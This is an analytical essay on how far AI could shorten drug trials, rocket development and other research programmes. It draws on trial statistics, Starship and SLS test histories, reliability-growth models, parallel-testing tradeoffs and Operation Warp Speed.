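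Amodei's one-year timeline is therefore possible for drugs with large effects, and a few trials have already been that fast. In 2013 researchers tested sofosbuvir, a new drug for hepatitis C, in a Phase III trial called NEUTRINO. They gave it to 327 patients together with two older drugs for 12 weeks, and 90% of the patients had no detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment ended. The researchers did not need a placebo group because the effect was so large and the result so quick to measure.

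Heart disease offers fewer chances of this kind. Patients in modern trials already take several effective drugs, so a new one has to prevent some of the events that still occur. AI might find a treatment that halves those events too, but nothing about pelacarsen suggests that such treatments are easy to find.

Safety testing also sets a minimum length. Under international guidelines, companies should treat at least 100 patients for a full year before a medicine for long-term use is approved. Such a drug therefore takes at least about a year to test, plus the time needed to recruit the patients, run the earlier phases and review the results.

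### Drugs that AI helped to find

Rentosertib, the best-known AI-designed drug, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. Software from the company Insilico Medicine identified a protein called TNIK as a promising target and then designed a molecule to block it. Insilico went from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate in 18 months. This stage, which comes before clinical trials, often takes three or four years.

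Insilico named the candidate in early 2021. The Phase III trial began in September 2026 and should end in October 2029, more than eight and a half years after the AI finished its main task. If the software had found the molecule overnight, Insilico would have saved another year and a half out of about ten.

A Phase IIa trial came in between. Trials of this kind are small, look mainly at safety and give a first hint of benefit. Insilico and its academic partners published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave 71 patients in China one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Among the 18 patients on the highest daily dose, the amount of air they could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

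That is encouraging for a disease in which lung capacity normally only declines, but the groups were tiny. The 95% interval for the treated group ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186, overlapping with the placebo group's interval, which ran from a loss of about 116 millilitres to a gain of about 76. Twelve weeks is also very short for a disease that kills over several years. The Phase III trial is meant to settle both doubts, which designing a better molecule cannot do.

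As a group, AI-discovered drugs have early success rates that look good. Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023, of which 21 (88%) had succeeded, compared with BIO's figure of 52% for drugs in general. In Phase II, four out of ten succeeded, compared with 29% for drugs in general.

With only ten drugs, the true Phase II success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so these data can't show that AI has improved the odds at the stage where most drugs fail. The Phase I advantage is less likely to be luck and suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, though some of the companies may also have chosen well-understood targets.

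If both rates held up, and AI-discovered drugs did as well as other drugs in later stages, about 18% of those entering Phase I would reach the market. Companies would need five or six programmes for each approval instead of about 13.

IQVIA's latest data also fit Teslo's argument, with success and speed moving independently. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes an early benefit for programmes that use AI. Yet in the same year, the time from Phase I to approval rose to match the longest of the past decade. This doesn't prove that AI can't speed up trials, because AI programmes are still too few to change an industry median much.

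### What regulators can shorten

If administration causes much of the delay, governments can reduce that delay without waiting for better AI. Australia has done the most to reduce it for early trials. Under its notification system, an ethics committee that includes doctors and toxicologists reviews the plan. Once the committee approves it, the researchers notify the national regulator and can begin. The regulator doesn't repeat the review, but it can inspect a trial and stop one that looks unsafe.

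In the United States, a company usually has to get an ethics board's approval and submit an Investigational New Drug application (IND) to the FDA before it can give a new drug to people. Teslo considers the two reviews largely redundant for most early trials of ordinary chemical drugs. She would let accredited ethics boards do the scientific review, with the FDA stepping in for riskier treatments such as new gene therapies. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that Australian sites take about half as long as American ones to start giving patients drugs, though this is only a rough estimate.

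The American government announced its own changes in June 2026, under a programme called Operation TrialBlazer. The largest potential time saving comes from the FDA specifying what manufacturing data it needs for a first trial. The FDA (2026) says that some companies had been submitting more than this, and that companies can save 6 to 12 months by preparing only what is required.

The FDA has also proposed an Expedited IND Pilot. Companies would prepare their applications with experienced research institutions, such as university hospitals, and submit each part when it was ready. The FDA hopes that better applications will give it fewer reasons to put a trial on hold. In June it was still asking for public comments, so nobody yet knows how much time the pilot would save.

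A third idea is the real-time trial, in which FDA reviewers see data as the trial produces it. Reviewers could then raise problems early and would have less to read at the end. A company might also move from one phase to the next without a long pause.

Each change affects a different part of the calendar:

| Change | What it could shorten | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Australian-style notification | Start-up of early trials | Recruitment and follow-up |
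| Clearer manufacturing rules | Preparation before Phase I | Everything after the first dose |
| Expedited IND Pilot | The time from finding a drug to the first dose | Everything after the first dose |
| Real-time trials | Gaps between phases, and the final review | The wait for events |

IQVIA counts its ten years from the start of Phase I, so most of the first three savings would not shorten that figure. They matter mainly for learning trials. If a learning trial takes six months to start and six months to run, halving the start-up time raises the number of successive trials researchers can complete in six years from six to eight.

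Real-time trials could affect more of the ten years, since the gaps and the review add up to 29 months in the rough budget above. They would have saved little time for pelacarsen. Montefiore Einstein's *Assessing the Impact of Lipoprotein (a) Lowering With Pelacarsen* reproduces the trial's registry entry, which gave 30 June 2026 as the expected end date, and Novartis announced the failure about two months later. Almost all of the previous six and a half years were spent finding patients and waiting for them to fall ill.

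The evidence on the length of individual trials therefore favours Narayanan and Kapoor, as well as Teslo. AI has shortened the search for a drug and may be raising the odds of success, but it has not yet made large trials noticeably faster. Changing the rules can reduce the administrative half of the delay, and AI can help there by drafting applications and matching patients to trials.

Amodei's figure of a year depends on AI finding drugs with much larger effects, which the present data can't rule out. We can test this when several AI-designed drugs for slow diseases reach Phase III. If they halve the risk of a heart attack or a fracture, each trial will need about a hundred events and could finish within a year or so of recruiting its patients. If the drugs succeed more often than others but cut risk by the usual fifth, each trial will still need close to a thousand events.

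## Whether rockets should be flown early or analysed first

A heart trial has to wait years for patients to fall ill, but a rocket test flight is often over within an hour. Most of the time between flights goes on building hardware, working out what went wrong and getting permission to fly again. Engineers can fly rough vehicles often and accept that some will explode, or they can spend years analysing and testing the parts so that the whole rocket works on its first flight. SpaceX flew its Falcon 1 and Starship rockets early, while NASA spent more than ten years on its Space Launch System (SLS) before the first flight.

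AI would presumably help more with analysing rockets than with building them, so the time it could save depends on how many faults engineers could have found without flying.

### What calculation misses

The classic example of a fault that engineers could not fix by calculation occurred in the F-1 engine, five of which lifted each Saturn V Moon rocket. The engine's injector, a metal plate about a metre across, sprayed kerosene and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber through many small holes. Pressure waves in such a chamber can disturb the burning, and the uneven burning then strengthens the waves. This effect, called combustion instability, can destroy an engine.

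*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) describes 44 early injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960. In 20 of them the engine became unstable on its own, with pressure swings larger than the average pressure in the chamber. In October 1962 the developers began a rescue effort called Project First. By September 1966 they had run about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development under this project, at a rate of nearly ten a week.

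The engineers tried 14 patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which NASA describes as copper dividers that split the plate into compartments. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* counts 210 injector designs in all. To find out whether an engine could recover from a disturbance, the team set off a small bomb inside it while it ran and timed how long the waves took to die away.

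With the early injectors, the waves lasted until someone cut off the fuel. Larger fuel holes helped because they made bigger, slower droplets that burned further from the plate, where the waves had less effect. The waves died away in 0.42 seconds on average in one injector with larger holes, and in 0.2 seconds with still larger holes. But the larger holes also brought a new kind of wave that kept coming back after it faded. After the engineers reduced that problem, a steady 500-hertz "buzz" appeared. They had to work in rounds, one after another, because nobody knew about the buzz until they had dealt with the earlier faults.

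Theory was little help at the time, and small model engines didn't burn exactly as the full-sized one did. Even in 1993, Oefelein and Yang considered full-scale test data the most reliable guide to designing a stable engine. Computers have improved greatly since then, so engineers today would probably need fewer firings. The F-1 programme did succeed, and all 65 of the engines that flew on the 13 Saturn V rockets worked.

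Some faults appear only in flight. In August 2008 Falcon 1 failed for the third time in a row because its first stage kept producing a little thrust after shutdown and hit the second stage. This thrust had not shown up on the test stand because the pressure left in the engine was lower than that of the surrounding air. SpaceX lengthened the delay between shutdown and stage separation, and the next rocket reached orbit eight weeks later. A careful enough reasoner could have predicted the collision from what SpaceX already knew, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares.

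Heating on re-entry is harder to predict. When NASA's Orion capsule returned from the Moon in December 2022, it had lost pieces of its heat shield. Engineers took two years to work out that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. They had missed the danger because their ground tests heated the material faster than the flight did, which made it porous enough for the gas to escape. A more realistic ground test might have revealed the problem, but the engineers would first have had to suspect that slower heating could be worse.

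Parts can also interfere with one another. On Starship's second flight, in November 2023, a blocked filter starved the first stage's engines of oxygen, according to FLYING's *FAA Closes Investigation Into SpaceX Starship Explosion*. The upper stage then caught fire while venting spare oxygen that it carried only to imitate the weight of a cargo, so the test itself had created the conditions for the fire.

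### What each approach has cost

Starship is the largest rocket ever flown. It has a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage usually called the ship. SpaceX intends to reuse both. SLS is a single-use rocket that launches astronauts towards the Moon in the Orion capsule, as part of NASA's Artemis programme.

| | Falcon 1 | Starship | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 5 (2006–2009) | 15 (April 2023 to November 2026) | 2 (November 2022 and April 2026) |
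| Failures | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Average interval | 10 months | 3 months | 40 months |
| Cost per flight | About $8 million (price) | About $100 million (outside estimates for building one) | At least $4.2 billion, with Orion and ground systems |
| Total spending | About $90 million | More than $15 billion by May 2026 | More than $55 billion by April 2026, with Orion and ground systems |

The Starship total comes from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its sale of shares. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026) reports that the total includes $3 billion spent in 2025, up from $1.84 billion the year before. George Scott, then NASA's acting inspector general, told Congress that SLS costs $4.2 billion per launch. Columbia Gorge News notes that this figure leaves out another $42 billion. The $55 billion total is from New Space Economy.

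Starship had flown 12 times by late May 2026, at a programme cost of about $1.25 billion per flight, compared with more than $27 billion for SLS. Only part of that gap is due to how the two organisations test. SLS has to carry a capsule that can keep people alive, and Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending* reports that NASA's auditors also blamed cost-plus contracts, which pay a company's expenses whatever they are.

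Starship's failure count also slightly favours SpaceX, because it includes only flights on which the ship didn't do its main job on the way up or in space. Flight 3 counts as a success, although SpaceX lost both stages on the way down.

A company can also prepare for years without spending as much as NASA does. Blue Origin took about a decade to develop New Glenn, which reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025. The booster was lost during its landing attempt, but the next one landed that November. SpaceX needed four launches to get Falcon 1 into orbit, and its Starship didn't enter orbit until its 14th flight, in September 2026.

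Part of that delay was deliberate. SpaceX kept the earlier flights just short of orbit so that a ship whose engines failed would fall into an ocean instead of circling the Earth and coming down somewhere unplanned. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that safety concerns slowed the testing of self-driving cars in the same way.

### One failure from launch to relaunch

Starship's seventh flight, on 16 January 2025, was the first with a redesigned ship. SpaceX lost contact with the ship after about eight and a half minutes, and it broke up over the Atlantic. Within hours Musk announced the likely cause, a leak of fuel and oxygen into a space above the engines that SpaceX calls the attic.

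Finding out why it had leaked took longer. *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'* (Wall, 2025) quotes SpaceX's conclusion that the ship vibrated several times more strongly in flight than in testing. The vibration strained the pipes and joints until they leaked, and the attic caught fire.

To reproduce the vibration, engineers held the next ship down and fired its engines for 60 seconds. They tried several levels of thrust and three versions of the fuel pipes in that one firing, according to SpaceX's account (reprinted in SatNews, 2025). *SpaceX completed the Starship crash investigation during FLIGHT flight 7* (2025) dates the firing to 12 February. SpaceX then changed the pipes, the fuel temperature and the thrust, and added vents and a nitrogen system to keep the attic from catching fire.

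The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, oversaw the investigation. According to Wall's *FAA closes investigation into SpaceX Starship Flight 7 explosion* (2025), the agency checked that SpaceX had made 11 corrections, and it let the next ship fly before the review was complete.

| Step | Dates in 2025 | Days | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 16 January | Under 1 | Nothing |
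| Diagnosis and preparing the ground firing | 16 January to 12 February | 27 | Reading the flight data and choosing what to test |
| Redesign and published findings | 12 to 24 February | 12 | Design work and writing, but not fitting the new parts |
| Approval and launch preparations | 24 February to 6 March | 10 | Paperwork on both sides |
| Rest of the FAA's review | 6 to 28 March | 22, after the next flight | Paperwork, with no effect on the flight date |

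The steps overlapped more than they appear to in the table, since engineers must have been working on new parts before the ground firing. The whole round took 49 days. If half of that was physical work, instant analysis and paperwork would cut the round to about 25 days, and SpaceX could fly twice as often.

SpaceX saved time by building the next Starship before it knew what was wrong with the last one. Starship first flew in April 2023, and its second flight came 212 days later. The first flight wrecked the launch pad, and the FAA (2023) required 63 corrections. SpaceX submitted its accident report after four months, and the FAA closed the investigation 18 days later. Another ten weeks passed before the second flight, partly because SpaceX needed a change to its license.

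The longest gap so far followed a successful flight. After Flight 11 in October 2025, SpaceX took 221 days to launch Flight 12 because it needed a new version of the rocket and a new launch pad. A booster meant for Flight 12 was also severely damaged in a ground test, and SpaceX scrapped it. AI can't shorten a gap like this much until it can speed up factories and construction, or help engineers avoid such accidents.

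After the work on Flight 7, Flight 8 failed at almost the same point. SpaceX gave a different cause, a fault in one of the engines. Flight 9 got further, but another leak sent the ship out of control. Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its ‘Exploding Starships’ Problem?* describes all three as essentially the same kind of accident, with leaks, fires and explosions in the fuel system. In June 2025 another ship exploded on its test stand. *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* reports that a nitrogen tank had burst because of damage that inspectors either couldn't detect or hadn't looked for carefully enough.

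SpaceX might therefore have gained more from a longer round with a better diagnosis than from a shorter one. If AI had found the weaknesses behind Flights 8 and 9 while engineers were investigating Flight 7, it would have saved two ships and several months. Cutting the analysis time to zero would have saved only a few weeks per round.

### How reliability grows

In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, compared the failures of several kinds of machine with the number of hours that engineers had tested them. He found that as testing continued and engineers fixed the faults, the average interval between failures grew as a power of the total testing time:

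average interval so far = T / N = k × T^α

- T is the total amount of testing, in hours or flights.
- N is the number of failures so far.
- k is a constant that depends on how reliable the machine was to begin with.
- α (alpha) is the growth rate, which is higher when engineers find and fix more of the causes. If they fix nothing, it is zero and the interval stays the same.

In practice α is often between 0.3 and 0.5. To make the interval ten times longer, engineers need 100 times as much testing if α is 0.5, and more than 2,000 times as much if it is 0.3.

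The average includes early failures whose causes engineers have since removed, so it makes the machine look worse than it now is. Rearranging the formula gives N = T^(1−α) / k. The slope of that curve is the current failure rate, and turning the rate upside down gives:

current interval = average interval so far / (1 − α)

Falcon 9, the rocket that SpaceX built after Falcon 1, fits the model reasonably well. It failed to deliver its main cargo for the first time on its 19th flight, in June 2015. By March 2026 it had flown about 620 times with a success rate above 99%, according to SpaceX, which means at least 100 flights per failure. Compared with the time of the first failure, the total number of flights had grown about 33-fold and the average number of flights per failure at least fivefold, which implies an α of about 0.5 or more.

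Starship has failed once every three flights on average. If its α is 0.5, it now fails once every six flights, and SpaceX would need about 4,200 flights in total to reduce that to once every 100. With an α of 0.6, it would need about 1,100. If AI could raise α from 0.5 to 0.6 by helping engineers learn more from each failure, it would save about 3,000 flights.

These totals are illustrations, because five failures are too few to estimate α. The failures also clustered at the start of each version. SpaceX lost the first two ships of the original version and the first three of the second before each version began to work. Duane's smooth curve does not account for a redesign that introduces new faults. The third version has done better, with four successful flights in 2026, although the boosters on the first two flights hit the sea at high speed.

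### Testing on a customer's flight

SpaceX learned to land Falcon 9's booster mostly on flights that customers had paid for. The booster lifts the rocket for the first few minutes, then separates from the upper stage, which carries the customer's satellite to orbit. Boosters had normally fallen into the sea after separation. SpaceX could try to land one without putting the satellite at risk, because the two had already separated.

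SpaceX tried to bring boosters down under control on seven such flights between September 2013 and April 2015. The early attempts ended in the sea, where it could practise slowing the booster without a landing platform. In January 2015 a booster ran out of the fluid that moved its steering fins and crashed into a landing platform at sea. Three months later a sticky valve made the engine respond too slowly, and the next booster tipped over. SpaceX landed one successfully that December.

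Seven separate test flights would have cost more than $400 million at the roughly $60 million SpaceX then charged for a launch. The tests did reduce the weight of satellite the rocket could launch, because the booster had to carry legs and keep some fuel for the landing. But SpaceX got a round of testing every few months from flights it was going to make anyway.

SpaceX now does the same with Starship, using its own Starlink internet satellites as cargo. On Flight 15, in November 2026, the ship released 26 of them. About 22 hours after launch, it returned to Texas, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it for the first time.

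This method works only for parts that can fail after the rocket has delivered its cargo. Engineers can't use it to test a risky new engine during the climb, because a failure could destroy the cargo. In June 2015, a Falcon 9 failed during its climb, destroying supplies for the International Space Station.

### Where each approach breaks down

Flying early is a poor way to learn about the later parts of a flight if the rocket keeps failing in the earlier ones. SpaceX wanted to study how the new ship's heat shield coped with re-entry, but it lost control of the ship before re-entry on Flights 7, 8 and 9, and so went nine months without a controlled re-entry, from November 2024 to August 2025. *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight* (Cardenas and Donaldson, 2025) reports that Musk considers a reusable heat shield the hardest part of the project. The Space Shuttle's heat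 shield took nine months to refurbish between flights.

Once the ship could survive the climb, SpaceX could run experiments that would be too dangerous with astronauts on board. On Flight 11 it deliberately left off some heat-shield tiles to see how much damage the ship could take, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX’s Starship Succeeds in Final Test Flight of 2025* (2025).

People on the ground can't always avoid the risk either. Debris from Flight 7 fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands and damaged a vehicle. Some cargoes are also impossible to replace. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, and the failure of any one of 344 parts or steps could have ruined the mission. NASA had built only one, so it had to rely on years of analysis and ground testing, and the telescope worked.

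Analysing first has the opposite weakness, because engineers who rarely fly get little practice and few results. Hydrogen leaked from SLS before its first flight in 2022, and The Space Review reports similar leaks in early 2026, before its second. In a February 2026 briefing transcribed in Rev's *Artemis Update*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, partly blamed the gap of more than three years, saying that teams lose their skills when they launch so rarely. Apollo missions flew every five months on average, according to Byrne (2026), and Isaacman wants SLS to fly every ten months.

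Two successful flights are also very weak statistical evidence that a rocket is reliable. A rocket that failed 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of two successes in a row. NASA nevertheless sent four astronauts around the Moon on the second flight of SLS, in April 2026, and they came home safely. NASA was confident in the rocket almost entirely because of analysis and tests of its parts. Starship has not yet carried anyone, though it has flown 15 times.

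Long preparation can also waste money on equipment that never flies. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects After Mission Termination* (2026) lists four Artemis systems, with contracts worth $5.9 billion, that NASA decided in 2026 to cancel or repurpose. One was a new upper stage for SLS. Its contract began at $962 million, and the auditors expected it to reach $3.7 billion.

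NASA has since moved some way towards SpaceX's approach. It had planned to land Artemis III on the Moon, but CBS News reports that NASA's safety panel worried about how many things the crew would be doing for the first time. The mission will now stay in Earth orbit, where astronauts will practise docking with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. The landing could follow in 2028, according to KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026).

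SpaceX will need to do more testing of its own before then. To reach the Moon, Starship has to refuel in orbit, which could take from six to 22 tanker flights. SpaceX hopes to try moving fuel between two ships for the first time in early 2027.

The irreducible delay in rocket testing is much shorter than in a heart trial. No natural process requires a round of testing to last 49 days, so AI could speed up rocket development a great deal if it also sped up the factories. This favours Amodei's view. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to Falcon 1's collision as a failure that better thinking would have prevented, but they need to show that most failures could be prevented this way. The F-1's instability and Starship's vibration suggest that many could not.

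SpaceX is developing a fourth version of Starship, which could provide a useful test. If the company relies heavily on AI to design it, and the rocket completes its first few flights without serious new faults, engineers will have good reason to think that analysis can replace many test flights. If SpaceX again loses the first two or three ships, AI will mainly have helped it prepare for the next flight sooner.

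## How far money can buy time

SpaceX saves months by building each Starship before it knows what went wrong with the last one, at the risk of wasting some of them. Experimenters in other fields can also trade money for time by running tests in parallel instead of one after another. The more that earlier results would have improved later tests, the less time the money buys.

### The price of fewer rounds

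Suppose an engineer has a dial with 1,000 settings and wants the lowest one at which a machine works. She knows the machine works at the top setting, and that if it works at one setting, it works at every higher one. She can start in the middle and halve the range with each test, so ten rounds of one test each are enough.

If each round takes a month, she may not want to wait ten months. She can finish in two by testing 31 evenly spaced settings in the first month, which narrows the answer to at most 32 neighbouring settings, and then 31 of those in the second. To finish in one month, she has to test every setting except the top one.

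| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Extra tests for each month saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 6 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 35 |
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 937 |

The first five months an experimenter saves cost very little, and the last month costs more than the other five combined. The extra money goes to tests she has to choose without seeing the results of earlier ones. If the machine fails at setting 500, she didn't need to test setting 200, but she can't know that when she runs both tests in the same month.

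With n settings and k rounds, the engineer needs about k × (n^(1/k) − 1) tests. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, proved that the number of tests has to grow in proportion to k × n^(1/k), so no search method can avoid this tradeoff between rounds and tests. She can reduce both if she starts with a better guess. For example, if she already knows that the answer is among 100 particular settings, a single round takes only 99 tests.

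In other problems, each step depends on the result of the one before, as in a treasure hunt. Imagine ten buildings with 1,000 lockers each. Someone is told which locker to open in the first building, and the note in each locker gives the number of the one he needs in the next building. If he makes ten trips, one to each building, he opens ten lockers. To save one trip, he has to visit two buildings on the same trip and open every locker in the later one, because he doesn't yet know which he needs. That raises his total to 1,009. To do the whole hunt in one trip, he has to open 9,001 lockers, the first one and all those in the other nine buildings.

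Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*, proved that no strategy does better. With k steps, m options at each step and d rounds, the smallest number of tests that always suffices is:

tests = (k − d) × m + d

Each round removed, from the first to the last, therefore requires m − 1 extra tests, which is 999 here. Research can be even harder to speed up, because researchers may not know the later steps in advance, as with the F-1 engine's buzz.

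### Patients instead of years

A clinical trial is unusually easy to run in parallel, because no patient's treatment has to wait for another patient's result. Take a heart trial that needs 844 events, enough to detect a 20% cut in risk. If 4% of the patients have an event each year, the trial needs 21,100 years of follow-up in total, which the organisers can divide among as many patients as they like:

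years = 844 / (0.04 × number of patients)

The costs below use the median of about $41,000 per patient that Moore and colleagues estimated in 2020.

| Patients | Years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.2 | $205 million |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | $410 million |
| 20,000 | 1.1 | $820 million |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | $1.6 billion |

Doubling the trial from 5,000 to 10,000 patients costs about $100 million for each year saved, while doubling it from 20,000 to 40,000 costs about $1.6 billion. These figures exaggerate the increase somewhat, because following a patient for six months costs less than following one for four years. A company with a very profitable drug might still pay for the larger trial.

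But the company could not get its answer in half a year, because that calculation assumes that all 40,000 patients join on the first day. Suppose it can recruit 20,000 a year, which would be extremely fast for a heart trial. Events would come slowly at first because few patients would be enrolled, and total follow-up would grow with the square of the time. The trial would reach 844 events after about 17 months, with about 29,000 of the 40,000 patients enrolled. To halve that time, the company would have to recruit four times as fast.

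The drug also needs time to act. Statins, for example, prevent a smaller share of heart attacks in the first year of treatment than in later years. If a drug that eventually cuts risk by 20% cuts it by only 10% at first, a short trial would need about 3,790 events instead of 844, so adding patients might not make the trial shorter.

### Operation Warp Speed

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence of what money can do when a government urgently wants a result. A vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to GAO. In 2020, critics of the American vaccine plan pointed out that no vaccine for a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval in under four years, according to BioCentury. The FDA authorised two vaccines that December, 11 months after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence.

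The first step was fast even without a special programme. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days after the sequence appeared. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that the first volunteer was injected 63 days after that decision.

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. It backed six vaccines of three types, two of which had never produced a licensed vaccine. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the companies overlapped steps that they would usually have taken in order:

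| Step | Usual practice | During the pandemic | What the companies or the public gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Finish the main ones before testing people | At least half the companies ran some alongside human trials, or relied on earlier vaccines of the same type | Some evidence of safety before the first injections |
| Choosing a dose | Look for the smallest dose that works | One company chose a dose with the best chance of working | Possibly some vaccine, if a smaller dose would have done |
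| Review between Phase II and Phase III | Six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company | Time to notice problems |
| Large-scale production | Wait until the trials look promising | Start during the trials | The cost of any doses that turned out to be useless |
| Safety follow-up before approval | At least six months after the last injection | A median of two months | Early knowledge of slow side effects |

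Every company that had started a Phase III trial by January 2021 did so before its Phase I trial had ended. But GAO found that all six companies first collected safety and antibody data from a small group. They kept the rounds of testing that depended on one another and cut most of the waiting between them.

The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* puts the total at more than $18 billion, including hundreds of millions of doses that the government bought before the trials ended. Companies might have had to throw many of those doses away, according to a 1619 Education profile of Moncef Slaoui, the programme's scientific head. Even so, Congress's first big relief law had cost over $2 trillion, so ending the pandemic a few weeks sooner was probably worth more than the whole programme.

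Backing six vaccines also reduced the risk that none would work. If each had a 50% chance of working and their failures were independent, the chance of all six failing would have been 1 in 64. But their failures were not fully independent, because all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six would have failed.

The first version of one of the six vaccines, from Sanofi and GSK, produced too weak an immune response in older people, so the companies had to change the formula and run another Phase II trial in 2021. They could not skip that trial even with the government's money, but the government had already paid for alternatives.

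### Why the vaccine trials ended so quickly

Pfizer planned to test its COVID-19 vaccine on 30,000 people and later raised the number to 44,000, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. The final analysis required at least 164 cases of COVID-19, according to the FDA's briefing (2020). By mid-November there were 170, with 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group.

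In Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine trial of about 30,400 people, 95 had fallen ill by 7 November 2020 and 196 two weeks later, 185 of them on placebo (FDA, 2020). Cases more than doubled partly because infections were rising in the United States and partly because more volunteers had reached 14 days after their second injection, when cases began to count.

Widespread illness greatly shortened Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine trial. At the rate the trial recorded, about 5.7% of the placebo group would have fallen ill in a year. At a tenth of that rate, the same volunteers would have needed more than two years of follow-up, instead of about three months, to produce as many cases.

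The infection rate explains little of the difference in follow-up time from a heart trial, though. Across both of Moderna's groups, people fell ill at a rate of about 3% a year, compared with 2.6% for events in the pelacarsen trial. Moderna needed about a twentieth of the follow-up time because it had nearly four times as many participants and needed about a fifth as many events. Money helped to recruit the participants. The companies could plan for so few events because they hoped for a much larger effect than a heart drug usually has, and the vaccine then prevented 94% of cases.

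Even an unlimited budget would not have made the last trial much shorter. The FDA wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up after the second dose, because side effects that a vaccine plausibly causes generally start within six weeks. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, so the doses and follow-up would take about 82 days. Pfizer started the trial on 27 July and applied for authorisation on 20 November, 116 days later. Injecting all 44,000 people on the first day would have saved about five weeks.

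Factories then became the main obstacle. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Companies had released 63.7 million by 31 January 2021. Staff at one plant told GAO they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Trained workers were also scarce, and officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 staff for quality control at two sites. A government can order equipment sooner, but extra money may only raise prices when every manufacturer wants the same glass vials and technicians.

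*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* argues that the decisive breakthrough was organisational, because the vaccine technologies already existed and the government made companies use them in parallel. Organisation clearly mattered, but overlapping steps produced measured savings of only months, and the whole programme was about nine years faster than usual. Part of the remaining difference came from rounds of testing that other projects had already done, since all six companies used experience from earlier vaccines of the same type. The virus was also a fairly easy target. Researchers have spent about 40 years and far more than $13 billion trying to make an HIV vaccine, and still don't have one.

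### The bomb and the genome

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, also paid for several methods at once in case any failed or took too long. A bomb needed either uranium rich in a rare isotope, uranium-235, or plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, and nobody knew which would be ready first. Engineers built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and reactors in Washington State to make plutonium. The project cost about $2 billion at the time.

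None of the three uranium enrichment methods worked well enough alone. They had begun as alternatives, but by 1945 the engineers were using them in sequence, passing slightly enriched uranium from one plant to the next. A planner who had chosen only the most promising method in 1942 would probably have finished later.

Parallel work at Los Alamos could not prevent a surprise with plutonium. The designers had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they measured the first samples from a reactor and found too much of an isotope that splits spontaneously, which would have made such a bomb fizzle. Nobody could have made that measurement without first building a reactor. But since 1943 a small group had been studying implosion, which squeezes the plutonium from all sides. The laboratory reorganised around this method and tested an implosion bomb in July 1945,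 a year after it gave up on the plutonium gun.

The Human Genome Project was easier to divide among laboratories, because scientists can cut DNA into pieces and read each one without knowing the letters in the others. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, after better methods and equipment sped up the work near the end.

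The Human Genome Project supports the argument that researchers will attack whatever is slowing them down, but the gain was modest. Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 made the whole project about 15% faster. Once good machines existed, having more of them did save a great deal of time, and the laboratories read most of the draft sequence between early 1999 and mid-2000. But the "finished" genome of 2003 left out about 8% of the DNA, mainly long repetitive stretches that those machines could not piece together. More of the same machines would not have filled the gaps, which scientists closed in 2022 with instruments that read much longer pieces.

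### Delays that remain

Growth is the most familiar delay that money cannot remove. A forester who plants a million acorns of a new variety of oak can learn a great deal about the young trees, but still has to wait 50 years to see how they do at that age. Ageing causes the same delay in clinical trials, where adding more people gives a more precise answer about the first five years of treatment but does not show what happens in the thirtieth.

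Some of these delays depend on the method. In 2018 plant scientists reported that wheat grown under lights for 22 hours a day could go through six generations a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse. That gain came from a better understanding of wheat. Buying more glasshouses would not have shortened the generations.

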